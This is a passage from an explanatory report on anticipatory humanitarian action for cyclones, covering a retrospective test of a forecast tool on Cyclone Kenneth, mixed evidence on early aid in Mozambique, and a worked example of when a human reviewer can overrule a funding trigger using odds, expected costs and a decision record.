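Cyclone Kenneth hit Mozambique in April 2019, the month after Cyclone Idai had affected about 1.85 million people there. Bradley and colleagues worked out which alerts their tool would have produced before Kenneth's landfall, and compared the level and timing of those alerts with the actual alerts and actions. They found that even a decision-maker who was moderately intolerant of uncertainty could have acted earlier with the tool, which might have reduced the storm's impact considerably.

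The test shows that available forecasts could have supported earlier action, but it is weak evidence that the tool leads to better decisions overall. Kenneth was a severe storm that did hit, so a rule that always recommended acting sooner would also have done well. The tool needs testing on storms that weakened or turned away, with false alarms counted. The researchers are also evaluating their own work. The London School of Economics' project page, *Hazard Impact Tracker*, describes a plan to bring the tool to market for insurers and aid agencies, with the insurance broker Aon among the partners.

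How much harm earlier action would have prevented is even less certain. Sant'Anna Magazine's *Cyclone Models and Anticipatory Action* (2026), which announces a talk by Frigg, presents reduced harm as a result of acting earlier. The later paper calls the reduction only potential, which is the better wording. The Mozambique Red Cross gave household items to 855 people before Tropical Storm Ana in 2022. The Feinstein International Center's *Why anticipatory action in Mozambique had no statistical impact* reports that researchers found no statistically significant difference in health or lost assets between recipients and similar people who had received nothing. This was one small distribution, and an evacuation might have done far more, but an early warning reduces harm only if it leads to help that works.

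### When to overrule a trigger

Letting a reviewer overrule a trigger makes decisions less consistent. Thompson and Gibbins (2026) draw on surveys and interviews with practitioners to identify a trade-off between adaptability and consistency, and LSE describes consistency as a priority for those who fund these plans. A plan can limit the inconsistency by giving the reviewer only a few hours to overrule the trigger, after which its result stands. It can also restrict the grounds for overruling to faulty data or specific evidence that the model doesn't use.

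A hypothetical cyclone plan for a coastal district has the same costs as before and releases $1 million when the probability of severe flooding reaches 25%. Three days before landfall, the model's estimate is 18%, so the plan will release nothing unless the reviewer intervenes.

The reviewer, a flood specialist, writes down her own estimate of 35% before opening the forecast. She then checks the river gauge and finds the water unusually high after an earlier storm. The model uses wind and rainfall but not river levels. In local records of 30 past storms, the river had been this high before six of the ten that caused severe flooding (60%) and four of the 20 that didn't (20%). A high river was therefore three times as common before the storms that caused severe flooding as before the others.

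She can combine this with the forecast by using odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

0.18 / 0.82 = 0.22

0.22 × 3 = 0.66

0.66 / (1 + 0.66) = 40%

At a 40% probability of a severe flood, spending $1 million avoids an expected loss of $1.6 million, so she should overrule the trigger and release the money. Thirty storms are a short record, but the probability stays above the break-even point of 25% as long as a high river is at least about 1.5 times as common before a severe flood as before other storms.

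The reviewer should not overrule the model because of the river level if the model already includes it, since she would be counting the same evidence twice. She also should not overrule it because she feels that storms have been worse lately, unless she can say what the model does not account for.

The reviewer needs stronger evidence to cancel a payment than to release one against the model's forecast. If she releases the money, the agency gains a net $3 million when the flood comes and loses $1 million when it doesn't, so she needs to be right more than one time in four. If she cancels a payment, the agency saves $1 million when she is right and loses a net $3 million when she is wrong, so she needs to be right more than three times in four. If the data are plainly faulty, such as a rainfall file containing only zeros, she has no forecast to overrule and should use the backup source.

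She writes the following before the storm arrives:

| Entry | What she records |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Model version, time of issue, 18% result and 25% trigger |
| Her first estimate | 35%, made before she saw the forecast |
| New evidence | Gauge reading, time and source, and confirmation that the model doesn't use river levels |
| Revised probability | 40%, with the calculation and the 30 storms behind it |
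| Decision | $1 million released, with the time, her name and the clause that gives her authority |
| Later check | The water level that will count as severe flooding, and who will measure it |

The later check uses the water level instead of the damage, because early aid may reduce the damage but can't lower the river. A colleague of the reviewer should measure it. If severe flooding follows, the squared error is 0.67 for the model's forecast and 0.36 for the reviewer's. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.03 and 0.16, respectively.

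The agency can't tell from one storm whether the reviewer or the model forecasts better. The reviewer should fill in the same form when she agrees with the model as when she disagrees, so that the agency can compare both sets of probabilities over many storms and several districts. If the reviewers' revised probabilities are less accurate than the model's, the agency should narrow the reviewers' power to overrule the model.

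The plan has to provide for all this beforehand, which Malawi's insurance policy did not do. Rehearsal helps too. According to the Climate Centre's *Scenario planning for anticipatory action in Madagascar*, the Malagasy Red Cross asked for help linking its new early-action plan to its existing contingency plans, and researchers proposed a scenario exercise. Such an exercise could include a storm just below the trigger, to test whether the reviewer can reach the person who releases the money in time.
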